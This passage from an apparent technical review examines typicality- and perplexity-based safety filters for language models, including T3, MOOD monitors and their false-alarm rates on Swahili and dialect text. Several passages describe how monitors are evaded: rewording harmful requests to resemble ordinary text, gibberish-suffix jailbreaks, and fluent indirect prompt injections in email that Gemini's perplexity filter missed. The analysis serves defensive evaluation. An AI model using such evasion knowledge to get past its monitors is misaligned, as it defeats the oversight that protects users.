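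A better model of safe text can make a worse filter. Suppose safe texts follow a bell curve around 0 and harmful texts follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of safe text flags both tails and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly placed all safe text far below 0 would rate higher values as more unusual, and its AUROC would be 0.92. Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with an image model that stood in for the true source of the data. That model detected photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96, while a partly trained copy reached 0.98. Developers therefore cannot choose between filters by how well they fit the reference set.

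### Scores that depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection, which is that density depends on how one writes the data down. If an invertible function $f$ relabels each point $x$ as $f(x)$, then in one dimension

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Transforming data with an invertible function lowers the density where the function stretches the space and raises it where the function squeezes points together. For example, if ordinary data lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, the point 0.2 has a density of 0.4 and the point 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so 0.2 looks more unusual. Recording the fourth power of each value instead loses no information, but the densities of these two points become 12.5 and 0.62, so 0.9 looks more unusual.

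Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some relabelling of the coordinates gives the points any positive densities. They also prove that a relabelling can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues has the same weakness because it also uses density. The likelihood ratio avoids it because relabelling divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

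A typicality filter judges how unusual a text is by its coordinates, which come from an embedding model. Two embedding models could preserve the same information about a set of texts and still produce different rankings of how unusual those texts are. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by linear changes, such as rotating or stretching the axes, but two embedding models seldom differ only in that way.

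The proofs don't apply directly to perplexity because they cover continuous data, which has a probability density, while a text is a sequence of separate tokens and has a probability. Le Lan and Dinh note that similar choices remain, including how to divide text into tokens. If a text has a total probability of $10^{-12}$, its perplexity is 100 when the model divides it into six tokens and 10 when it uses twelve. To show the effect of fine categories, Li and colleagues describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of individual breeds will typically make any dog look about 100 times as unusual as any cat, and this difference doesn't help to detect other animals.

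### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if outliers may come from anywhere, no algorithm trained only on ordinary examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, however many examples it has. With a single class of ordinary data and the usual neural-network detectors, one case in which ordinary data and outliers overlap is enough to rule out such an algorithm.

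The table of text types shows why overlap is damaging. The rule that makes the fewest total errors flags nothing if less than about 16.5 per cent of all texts are harmful, and flags all of C if the share is a little higher. Safe examples contain no information about the share, but Fang and colleagues require one algorithm to succeed whatever the share is. An operator who fixes a false alarm rate in advance has an easier task, but still doesn't know where the harmful texts are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis to AUROC and finds that learning under that measure also requires a special condition.

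Safe and harmful texts almost certainly overlap. A worried parent and someone planning self-harm can ask the same question about what dose of a medicine is dangerous. No filter that reads only the question can judge both correctly, whether it is a harm classifier or a typicality filter. The practical question is how much of the harmful text is in the overlap.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection isn't always learnable when safe and harmful inputs do not overlap, even if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. Any collection of safe examples has gaps between them, and harmful inputs could lie in gaps too small for those examples to reveal.

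Fang and colleagues found an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different messages of 1,000 tokens, so the exception is of no practical use.

Flagging unusual text can work if every harmful text lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every text that safe users could send. A nearest-neighbour filter can then accept any text within $\tau$ of a reference text and flag the rest. It never misses a harmful text, and its false alarms shrink towards zero as the reference set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure reduces to this filter under the same assumption. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues works in the long run when such a gap exists and the space of inputs is bounded.

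"The long run" may require a very large number of examples. If safe text fills a region ten times as wide as $\tau$, covering it takes on the order of 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and $10^{20}$ in twenty. A reference set of 40,000 texts can cover the region only if ordinary texts vary in far fewer ways than the 1,024 dimensions of an embedding would allow.

### The reply from learned embeddings

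Defenders of typicality filters can accept all these theorems. The impossibility results cover every conceivable kind of outlier, but a safety filter only has to detect harmful text written by people or language models. Encoders trained on vast amounts of text may place much of that harmful text in regions of its own, even without labels. Le Lan and Dinh's result supports this reply as well as the objection, because some coordinates make a density score useless while others make it rank texts almost exactly by how harmless they are. Training an encoder might produce coordinates closer to the second kind.

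Researchers can therefore measure the gap between safe and harmful text for each encoder. T3's high AUROC on toxic comments suggests that a gap exists for some kinds of harm, but a convincing measurement also has to rule out differences in topic.

Such a measurement requires a sample of harmful texts, which typicality filters are supposed to work without, but a test sample can be much smaller than a training sample. The result also applies only to the harms in the sample. An attacker who knows the reference set can rewrite a request until it falls within $\tau$ of an ordinary text, and if the request is still harmful, the gap disappears.

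## Whether harmful text lies far from ordinary text

Theory doesn't settle whether a gap separates safe text from harmful text, so measurements are needed. *Trust The Typical* reports most of the available measurements, and the results differ sharply between kinds of harm. With the one-class SVM, T3's AUROC was above 0.96 on all six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, but much lower on most collections of plainly worded requests for something dangerous.

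### Plainly worded requests

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on six collections of harmful requests, many of them short and direct. The table gives AUROC, with the best result from any harm classifier or moderation service in the rivals column and the results for simple distance scores in the last two columns.

| Collection | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best rival | Near neighbours | Mahalanobis |
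|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

T3 did best on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but another method did better on each of the other four collections. On XSTest, the one-class SVM did little better than guessing. Each version of T3 did better than the other on some collections, and a developer with no harmful examples can't tell which to use.

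In the Mahalanobis column, the AUROC is below 0.5 on five of the six collections, so the harmful requests tended to lie closer to the centre of the reference set than the held-out safe prompts did. On MaliciousInstruct, a filter that flagged the most ordinary prompts first would have reached an AUROC of 0.78. The worry that harmful texts might be blander than safe ones is therefore justified for this score. The form of the prompts may explain much of this, since a harmful request is often one fluent sentence, while the safe prompts include pasted passages, chat messages and odd tasks.

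The reference set may also be part of the problem. In the main text, Ganguly and colleagues list three sources for it and say it contains nothing toxic. In an appendix, they add a fourth, the Anthropic collection of preferred chatbot responses, which they elsewhere say contains extensive toxic content. If a quarter of the reference set came from that collection, some harmful requests may have had close neighbours among the "safe" texts.

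### Texts that differ by a few words

That Anthropic collection, hh-rlhf, is also the one on which every method did no better than guessing at which responses people had rejected. The two responses in a pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a distance score has little difference to measure.

This test is too harsh, though, because a rater may have rejected a response for being dull or unhelpful, and the preferred one may have been just as offensive. The harm classifiers also failed, so the labels are probably part of the problem. The result shows that distance can't detect a distinction that barely affects the embedding, but it leaves open how often real harm is that subtle.

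T3 achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, an attack that rewords harmful demands as a student's questions, which suggests that harmful text can lie far from ordinary text. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the prompts express harmful intent in an atypical way. But all the attacks came from one method of rewording, while the 250 safe prompts came from Dolly, a collection of general instructions, so T3 may have recognised the student's way of asking instead. Harmless study questions in the same style would show whether it had, but the test didn't include any.

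The method needs outliers to differ from the reference set in their embeddings, and its image version shows more clearly how performance declines steadily as that difference shrinks. In *Forte*, Ganguly and colleagues used photographs of golden retrievers as the reference set and had an image generator alter such photographs to varying degrees. The AUROC was 0.98 for the strongest alteration and fell to 0.94, 0.83 and 0.68 as the alterations became weaker. It was only 0.59 for ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs that imitates the original ImageNet.

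For text, the relevant difference is between a harmful request and the harmless requests most like it. XSTest comes close to testing this because it includes harmful prompts written as contrasts to harmless ones with similar wording. T3 scores low on XSTest, as one would expect if the embeddings reflect that contrast only weakly. MOOD's monitors similarly missed fluent lies about failed tool calls.

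### Recognising where a text came from

In most of T3's tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different sources. The safe texts are held-out chatbot instructions, while the harmful texts in the toxicity tests are social media posts, comments on news articles and fragments of web pages. A filter that could only tell these kinds of text apart would do very well on the tests.

This can mislead badly. Suppose that distance scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, with a mean of 0 for chatbot instructions, 3 for harmless tweets and 3.2 for hateful tweets.

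| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hateful tweets against instructions | 0.99 |
| Harmless tweets against instructions | 0.98 |
| Hateful tweets against harmless tweets | 0.56 |

The first row, reported alone, would look like evidence of an excellent hate speech detector. Ganguly and colleagues report only comparisons of that kind for toxicity, although several of their collections also contain harmless posts they could have used as a control.

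Their earlier paper, *Forte*, shows that the method can separate images by source or style even when none of them are harmful. It was used to distinguish knee and other MRI scans in one public dataset from scans in another, and the version with the one-class SVM reached an AUROC of 1.00 in all three comparisons. The paper presents this as a strength because a hospital may want to know about differences that a person looking at the scans would not notice. The method also detected artistic renditions of objects that the reference set showed in photographs, with an AUROC of 0.94.

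However, the simpler distance scores did far worse than T3 on the toxicity collections, so a text's source isn't obvious enough for every method to use. T3 picks up a finer difference than these scores do, but the tests don't show whether that difference lies in the hateful content or in the text being a tweet.

T3 had the best AUROC on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, at 0.89 on the part that people labelled. But this test has a different flaw, because Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or written in an adversarial style. T3 therefore got credit for flagging a harmless prompt that looked like a jailbreak, while a harm classifier that correctly let it through was marked as missing it. The safe half again came from the instruction collections.

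OR-Bench is the best of these tests on this point because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. T3's good result there is decent evidence that distance can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. But the reference set consisted of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the toxic prompts may differ from the safe ones in topic or phrasing.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried to help the encoders by placing a short safety analysis, written by a language model, in front of each prompt before embedding it. With the analysis added, the one-class SVM's AUROC on OR-Bench fell from 0.934 to 0.858. They suspect that the analysis made borderline safe prompts look more like harmful ones.

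Larger encoders didn't widen the gap either. The next table gives the AUROC of T3 with the one-class SVM.

| Test set | Original encoders | 4-billion-parameter encoder | 8-billion-parameter encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.968 | 0.881 | 0.921 |
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.968 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

Ganguly and colleagues take the experiment as proof that T3's advantage comes from its method rather than its encoders, since rival distance scores were still worse. They don't explain why T3 declined or say whether they replaced all three original encoders with a single larger one. If they did, losing the combination could explain the drop. Either way, the distance between safe and harmful text depends a good deal on the embedding model.

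### What FPR@95 counts

The claims about false alarms are based on FPR@95. *Trust The Typical* and *Forte*, both by Ganguly and colleagues, define it as a false alarm rate, but their published numbers don't fit this definition.

The OR-Bench test had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and the HILL test had 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks. The table multiplies T3's published FPR@95 by the size of each group. If the rate is a share of that group, the result must be a whole number.

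| Test | FPR@95 | Times the number of harmful texts | Times the number of safe texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, Gaussian mixture | 0.2217 | 133.0 | 332.6 |
| OR-Bench, one-class SVM | 0.2517 | 151.0 | 377.6 |
| HILL, both versions | 0.0435 | 2.0 | 10.9 |

Rounding can't explain the 0.2217 in the last column, because with 1,500 safe prompts, 332 flags would give 0.2213 and 333 would give 0.2220. Of the 18 FPR@95 values in the OR-Bench table, 17 are multiples of 1/600, and 14 of those can't be multiples of 1/1,500. A random four-decimal value between 0 and 1 would match a multiple of 1/600 about 6 per cent of the time.

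The collections of harmful requests fit the same pattern. AdvBench has 520 requests, and every value in its column is a multiple of 1/520. For example, T3's values of 0.1577 and 0.1731 correspond to 82 and 90 requests. MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, and all but one of its values are multiples of 1/100.

Llama Guard 3 provides an independent check, because it only gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. Suppose it accepted 1,394 of the 1,500 safe prompts in OR-Bench and 89 of the 600 toxic ones. Its AUROC would then be

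$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1394}{1500}+\frac{511}{600}\right)=0.8905,$$

which is the published value. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, would be

$$\frac{2\times1394}{2\times1394+89+106}=0.9346$$

with safe text as the positive class. That is also the published value. If its FPR@95 of 0.1483 were instead the share of safe prompts flagged, the same AUROC would imply an F1 of about 0.81 or 0.91, depending on which class is positive.

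The figures therefore appear to be the share of *harmful* prompts that a filter lets through when it flags about 5 per cent of the safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues point to released code on their conference poster, and running it would show whether this is correct. The toxicity collections are too large for the same arithmetic, so this interpretation applies to them only if the same code produced those results.

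Ganguly and colleagues report in their abstract that T3 reduces false positives by up to 40 times compared with specialised safety models. The largest gaps come from comparisons like that on OffensEval, where the FPR@95 is 2.0 per cent for T3 and 75.2 per cent for DuoGuard. If these are miss rates, T3 misses far fewer offensive posts than DuoGuard when both flag about 5 per cent of the safe texts, which would be an impressive result but not a reduction in false positives.

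The choice of baseline also inflates T3's reported advantage. Ganguly and colleagues call DuoGuard the best baseline on OffensEval, but Perspective API did better, with an FPR@95 of 51.7 per cent. On Davidson, another collection of tweets, they compare T3's 3.5 per cent with DuoGuard's 61.7 per cent, although Perspective scored 10.7 per cent. On CivilComments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, at 14.1 per cent against 17.2 per cent.

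Ganguly and colleagues report a 75 per cent reduction in over-refusals on OR-Bench. This claim is weakened most if FPR@95 counts misses, because the comparison then holds over-refusal at roughly 5 per cent for every method and can't show that one method refuses less than another. It would then show that T3 with the Gaussian mixture missed 133 of 600 toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 missed 89, but it flagged 7 per cent of the safe prompts. Nobody has published how many safe prompts T3 would flag in order to catch 95 per cent of the toxic ones, and AUROC doesn't determine that number.

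If about 5 per cent of safe prompts were flagged, T3 with the one-class SVM would miss 17 per cent of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, 59 per cent in HarmBench, 68 per cent in MaliciousInstruct and 88 per cent in both BeaverTails and XSTest. Competing filters also did badly at this threshold. PolyGuard missed 65 per cent of HarmBench and 87 per cent of XSTest, although a version of Llama Guard 3 with graded scores missed only 36 per cent of HarmBench.

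### Help from the neighbours

Two of T3's four measures, recall and coverage, depend on the other texts under test, and these two account for most of its accuracy at a strict threshold. In the ablation, FPR@95 was about 1 to 2 per cent with all four measures, but rose to between 20 and 35 per cent when recall and coverage were removed, leaving only precision and density.

Even those numbers may overstate the method's performance. The full filter had an FPR@95 of 1.6 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts in the ablation, but the figure was 17 to 18 per cent in the main comparison. Ganguly and colleagues don't explain the difference, but something about the ablation evidently made the task easier.

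*Forte* acknowledges that recall and coverage turn the method into a two-sample test, which compares a whole batch with the reference set. The paper argues that this is usually no problem in production, because production inputs are also a mixture of normal and anomalous, but it overlooks the proportions. If a filter scored a benchmark of 15,000 safe and 10,000 harmful texts as one batch, that batch would be 40 per cent harmful, whereas ordinary traffic might be 0.1 per cent harmful.

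The effect of the proportions follows from T3's definitions. Take a text of a kind that is $LR$ times as common among harmful texts as among safe ones, and let $\pi$ be the harmful share of the batch. If the batch and the reference set are large and of equal size, the batch contains $1-\pi+\pi LR$ times as many texts of this kind as the reference set does. T3 draws a ball around the text that reaches its $k$-th neighbour in the batch. On average, that ball contains

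$$\frac{k}{1-\pi+\pi\,LR}$$

reference texts. The next table uses $k=5$ and $LR=20$, which describes a text that is strongly associated with harm.

| Harmful share of the batch | Average number of reference texts in the ball | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 10 per cent | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| 1 per cent | 4.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 per cent | 4.9 | 0.97 |
| None of the other texts | 5.0 | 0.97 |

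In the half-harmful batch, the text stands out because many similar texts are close to it, which keeps the ball small. When harm is rare, recall and coverage are almost the same as in harmless traffic. A lone text far from everything else has the same advantage, as with the outlier at 9 in the earlier toy example.

AdvBench may be an example of crowding. Its requests are quite repetitive, and T3 scored 0.96 there although both simple distance scores were below 0.5. Batch size can't explain every result, since BeaverTails has thousands of prompts and T3 did badly on it.

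A filter for a service with mostly harmless users would have to rely mainly on precision and density. If FPR@95 measures the share of harmful prompts missed, the ablation suggests that such a filter would miss 20 to 35 per cent of them while flagging 5 per cent of safe prompts. With a million harmless and a thousand harmful prompts a day, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms and catch 650 to 800 harmful prompts, so roughly one flag in 70 would be correct.

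An operator could still use recall and coverage to detect a campaign in which many people, or one person with many accounts, send similar prompts at the same time. That might well be useful, but it is a different task from judging one person's question.

In the speed test of T3's live version, the reference set had 1,000 texts and T3 scored answers in batches of 32. If T3 learned its normal values from two halves of 500, recall would average 0.01 in training with $k=5$, but 5/32, or 0.16, in a harmless batch of 32. The filter would then treat every answer as strange unless it corrected for batch size. Ganguly and colleagues reported this version's running time but not its detection rates.

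### Gibberish and fluent harm

Perplexity filters avoid the batch problem because they score each text alone. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested one on prompts to which a program had added a string of meaningless tokens. The filter caught at least 99 per cent of the attacks on each of five open chatbots with six or seven billion parameters.

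The perplexity filter passed every one of the same harmful requests when they lacked the added string of gibberish. Jain and colleagues deliberately set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that only the gibberish could exceed it. The pass rate on plain requests is therefore not a finding in itself.

At that threshold, the filter also flagged an average of 6.3 per cent of harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary chatbot tasks. The flagged instructions were less predictable to the language model than any harmful request in AdvBench. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch even one of those requests would therefore flag at least that share of the harmless instructions.

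A second version checked the text in stretches of ten tokens, to catch short bursts of gibberish in long prompts. It flagged 8.9 per cent of the harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues considered error rates like this too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the same split in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They studied instructions that an attacker hides in an email or calendar entry that Gemini reads for a user. A perplexity filter set to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts worked well on strings of random-looking tokens, but the best attack written in natural language still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. They also warn that harmless code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity.

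A hidden instruction needn't be harmful text in the usual sense. "Forward this message to the following address" is a normal thing to write in an email, and the harm depends on who wrote it and who obeys it. The Gemini result is therefore more informative about filters that check wording without context than about hate speech or dangerous requests. It does confirm that text can do damage while reading naturally.

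People who know about a filter can also imitate ordinary traffic, so results on fixed collections of text probably overstate how well the filter would stop them.

### A test with matched texts

A fair test would compare harmful and harmless texts that share a source, a topic and a style. For example, it would compare hateful posts with harmless posts from the same platform about the same groups of people. It would also compare a request for help with a break-in to a locksmith's question of similar length and tone. XSTest's contrasting prompts are a start, but a usable test would need many more of them and several people to check the labels.

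The tester would use the same filter to score three groups: ordinary texts like those in the reference set, harmless texts that match the harmful ones in source and style, and the harmful texts themselves. Comparing the first two groups measures how strongly the filter reacts to source and style, while comparing the last two measures how strongly it reacts to harm. Published results mostly compare ordinary texts with harmful ones, which mixes the two effects.

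To resemble real use, a tester would give the filter each harmful text alone or in a batch of harmless traffic. The tester would set the threshold on separate harmless texts and report misses and false alarms under those names instead of relying on FPR@95. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1 per cent to within about 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 harmless texts, while 1,000 harmful texts are enough to measure a miss rate to within about three points.

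If T3 kept an AUROC near 0.95 between the matched groups, that would be strong evidence of a real gap between harmful and ordinary text, at least for the harms and encoders tested. If its AUROC fell towards the 0.58 it had on XSTest, most of its success on toxic comments would have come from recognising tweets.

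## How often harmless requests in minority languages are flagged

A harmless question in Swahili shares almost no words with an English reference set, so a filter that measures distance from that set may well flag it. How often this happens depends on how the filter represents text, and developers seldom publish counts of these flags. Feng and colleagues published them for the monitors they tested on MOOD.

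### The Swahili test

The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations of the same kind as the training data, machine-translated into Swahili, so only the language is new. Each monitor kept its usual threshold, at which it flags 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of Swahili conversations that each monitor flagged, next to its published average for catching harmful conversations. All the monitors used Gemma 2 9B.

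| Monitor | Harmless Swahili flagged | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Classifier with perplexity | 10.9 | 43.1 |
| Classifier with Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 44.8 |
| Classifier with both | 97.8 | 45.7 |
| Classifier with stated uncertainty | 1.1 | 41.2 |
| Classifier with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 7.6 | 44.8 |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised detection by six points, but the monitor flagged almost everything in Swahili. Perplexity caused far fewer false flags, possibly because language models tend to split words from less common languages into many short tokens, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict, which lowers the average perplexity. Feng and colleagues don't investigate this.

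For the "stated uncertainty" row, Feng and colleagues prompted another language model to state how certain it was that the assistant had behaved properly. On one base model, this raised detection by 2.4 points, with hardly any false alarms in Swahili. But on the other five base models, its effect on detection ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.9, and they ran the Swahili test on only one model.

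The last row is the most encouraging for typicality filters. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut false alarms from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent without changing average detection. Feng and colleagues conclude that such false alarms are very easy to remove, but 7.6 per cent is still more than seven times the rate for familiar text, so a Swahili speaker would remain much more likely to be wrongly stopped.

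The 7.6 per cent figure may also be imprecise, because the test may have used fewer than 500 conversations. Two rates in the column, 10.9 and 1.1 per cent, are impossible with 500 conversations, but all of the rates are possible with 184. If the test used 184, the filter flagged 14 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 12 per cent.

The classifier's score of zero is weak evidence that it can judge Swahili requests, because a classifier that understood no Swahili and passed all of it would score the same. MOOD contains no set of harmful Swahili conversations that could separate the two cases. The unchanged detection rate after adding the 20 samples therefore doesn't cover harmful Swahili requests, which those samples may have made harder to catch.

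Machine translation is another weakness of the test. One conversation is a knock-knock joke whose English punchline depends on "orange" sounding like "aren't you", a pun that doesn't work in the translation. People who chat in Swahili would tell different jokes, and many would mix in slang or English, which could make their messages look more or less familiar to the monitor.

An operator who watches only the overall false alarm rate could easily overlook a problem of this size. Suppose a service receives a million harmless conversations a day, of which 5,000 are in Swahili. If the monitor flags 1 per cent of the others and 98.4 per cent of the Swahili ones, the overall rate is only 1.5 per cent, even though Swahili accounts for a third of the false alarms and just one in 200 conversations.

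### Why a small group looks distant

A simple illustration shows how a group's share of the reference set affects its distance score. Suppose texts vary in only one direction. Texts in the majority language have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and texts in a minority language have a mean of $d$ and the same standard deviation. If the minority language makes up a share $p$ of the reference set, the mean of the whole set is $pd$ and its variance is $1+p(1-p)d^2$. The centre of the minority group lies $(1-p)d$ from that mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is

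$$D^2=\frac{(1-p)^2d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}.$$

The next table uses $d=10$. The last column follows a text at 5, halfway between the two groups, which belongs to neither.

| Minority share of the reference set | Distance of the minority's centre | Distance of the text halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 per cent | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 per cent | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 per cent | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 3, the filter would flag a typical minority text when the group's share is 1 per cent and pass it when the share is 10 per cent. Including the group moves the mean towards it, but mainly increases the variance, so the same gap gives a lower score.

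As the last column shows, the increase in variance also brings the halfway text below the threshold at a share of 10 per cent, although nobody added anything like it to the reference set. If that text were an attack, adding the minority language to the reference set would have let it through. A nearest-neighbour filter largely avoids this problem, as in the earlier example with two clumps.

MOOD's 20 samples were a far smaller share than any in the table. They made up about 0.02 per cent of the 85,164 labelled training conversations, and somewhat more of the safe ones, which are the only ones used to define the distance. At a share of 0.02 per cent, a group at $d=10$ would still have a distance of 9.9, but a group at $d=1{,}000$ would drop to about 65. For very distant groups, $D^2$ approaches a ceiling of $(1-p)/p$, which depends only on the group's share, $p$.

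A few samples can therefore help a great deal, but only if the group starts extremely far away. The Swahili conversations may well have started that far away, because a model's activations can have directions in which English conversations hardly vary. A conversation that scored 60 across all other directions combined and 65 in one such direction would have a total of $\sqrt{60^2+65^2}\approx 88$, which is high but within MOOD's usual range of 50 to 100. This would be consistent with a false alarm rate that drops sharply but stays above 1 per cent.

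Nearest-neighbour scores also penalise small groups, though less severely. Suppose each language fills a region of the same size and shape, and texts within it vary in $q$ independent ways. If the reference set has 100 times as many English texts as Swahili ones, a Swahili text's nearest neighbours are about $100^{1/q}$ times as far away as an English text's. This factor is 10 when $q$ is 2 and 1.6 when $q$ is 10. English text mostly determines the threshold, so even a factor of 1.6 could put many Swahili texts over it.

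### What research on other outlier detectors found

Researchers noticed this problem in outlier detection before anyone built these filters for chatbots. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) considers a dataset that is 75 per cent men and 25 per cent women, where the distance measure tends to place people of the same sex closer together. If a man and a woman are equally unusual by human judgement, the woman gets the higher outlier score. The man's nearest neighbours are mostly other men, who are close to him, while the woman has fewer women near her, so her nearest neighbours include men who are farther away.

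The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. It can flag too little as well as too much. It may miss a minority whose points are packed tightly together, because each point's neighbours have equally crowded surroundings. A filter based on LOF might therefore pass a compact cluster of Swahili texts that a Mahalanobis filter would flag.

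In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) varied the relative sizes of two groups in simulated data. As the minority's share fell, the detector gave its members higher outlier scores and flagged them more often relative to the majority. Removing the label that records group membership doesn't solve this, because other features often reveal the group. Group membership is even harder to hide from a text filter, because the words themselves reveal the language.

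One relevant experiment used 3,982 tweets. A language model sorted them into African-American English and mainstream English, and only tweets it classified with a probability above 0.7 were kept. Mainstream tweets outnumbered the others four to one, and 5 per cent of each group were abusive. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error served as the outlier score. It flagged 3.7 per cent of the mainstream tweets and 10.2 per cent of those in African-American English.

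Those rates include abusive tweets, but abuse can't explain the difference. Even if the detector had caught every abusive tweet in African-American English, it would still have flagged at least 5.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It flagged at most 3.9 per cent of harmless tweets in mainstream English. The detector distinguished between the dialects better than it detected abuse, which it hardly recognised in either group (its AUROC was 0.57 for mainstream English and 0.55 for African-American English).

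Being rare isn't enough to make a group look unusual, though. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, ran two detectors on 63,233 photographs of faces with 111 labelled attributes, such as "gray hair" or "wearing hat". They proposed three causes of unfair flagging:

- the group is rare in the data;
- its photographs vary in ways that don't matter, such as different hats;
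- the labels that define the group are unreliable.

They expected all three factors to cause unfair flagging by making a group's images hard for the network to compress. Unfair flagging correlated most strongly with difficulty of compression and least strongly with group size, but no single factor explained all the cases. More than 70 per cent of the comparisons were roughly fair, meaning the flag rates with and without the attribute differed by less than a fifth. One detector flagged bearded people more than three times as often as others in a collection of celebrity portraits, but flagged both groups about equally often in a broader collection that included politicians and athletes.

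For a text filter, this suggests that false alarms depend on more than a language's share of the reference set. A language that the embedding model represents badly could produce many false alarms even with a fair number of reference texts. The celebrity collection, the narrower of the two, also produced more unfairness on average, which is a warning for developers who build a reference set from one kind of source. It is uncertain how far results on faces apply to text, but the tweets suggest that at least the basic problem occurs in both.

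### Remedies and their price

Shekhar and colleagues change how the detector learns. Their training objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{parity}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}.$$

The parity term penalises any correlation between a text's score and its group. A detector that flagged texts at random would also avoid this penalty, so the ranking term rewards the new detector for keeping the original order of the most unusual texts within each group. The detector needs group labels only during training.

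The next table compares the original detector with the paper's own on three real datasets. The smaller groups are tweets in African-American English, women in census records, and credit-card customers aged 25 or under. Flag rates are in per cent, with the larger group's rate first.

| Data | Flagged before | Flagged after | AUROC for the small group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3.7 and 10.2 | 4.9 and 5.3 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
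| Census income | 3.6 and 4.3 | 5.0 and 5.1 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Credit | 4.5 and 6.4 | 4.7 and 6.6 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The method almost closed the gap for tweets without reducing detection, although detection was already poor. On the credit data, it left the gap largely unchanged. The comparison also favours equal flag rates, because Shekhar and colleagues made true outliers equally common in each group. If harm were more common in one group, equal flag rates would mean more misses there or more false alarms elsewhere.

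Deepak P and Abraham instead adjust the distances. If the original method flags too many members of small groups, theirs shortens the distances between people of different groups. A single setting controls by how much. On four datasets, this reduced one measure of unfairness by about 30 per cent on average while replacing at most about one in nine flagged cases. The replacements had nearly the same outlier scores as the cases they displaced. The datasets had no labels for true outliers, so these results don't show how the change affected detection. The method also needs to know each person's group when it scores them, which may be unlawful in areas such as employment.

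A simpler remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which Livanos and Davidson discuss but don't test. This is fairly easy for languages, because software can identify the language of most messages and an operator needs only a sample of harmless messages in each language. It is more awkward for dialects, because the system would have to treat users differently based on a guess at something close to their ethnicity.

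Setting a separate threshold for each language can also reveal that a filter barely distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, with a mean of 0 for harmless English, 2.7 for harmless Hindi and 2.9 for harmful Hindi. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless English catches 72 per cent of harmful Hindi, but also flags 65 per cent of harmless Hindi. If the operator raises the threshold for Hindi until it flags only 1 per cent of harmless messages, the filter catches just 1.7 per cent of harmful ones, because nearly all of its apparent success came from recognising Hindi.

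Leaving the problem alone also has a downside. Shekhar and colleagues warn that people often train the next system on flagged cases, so a group that the first detector flags too often can end up over-represented in the new training data.

### Trained classifiers fail as well

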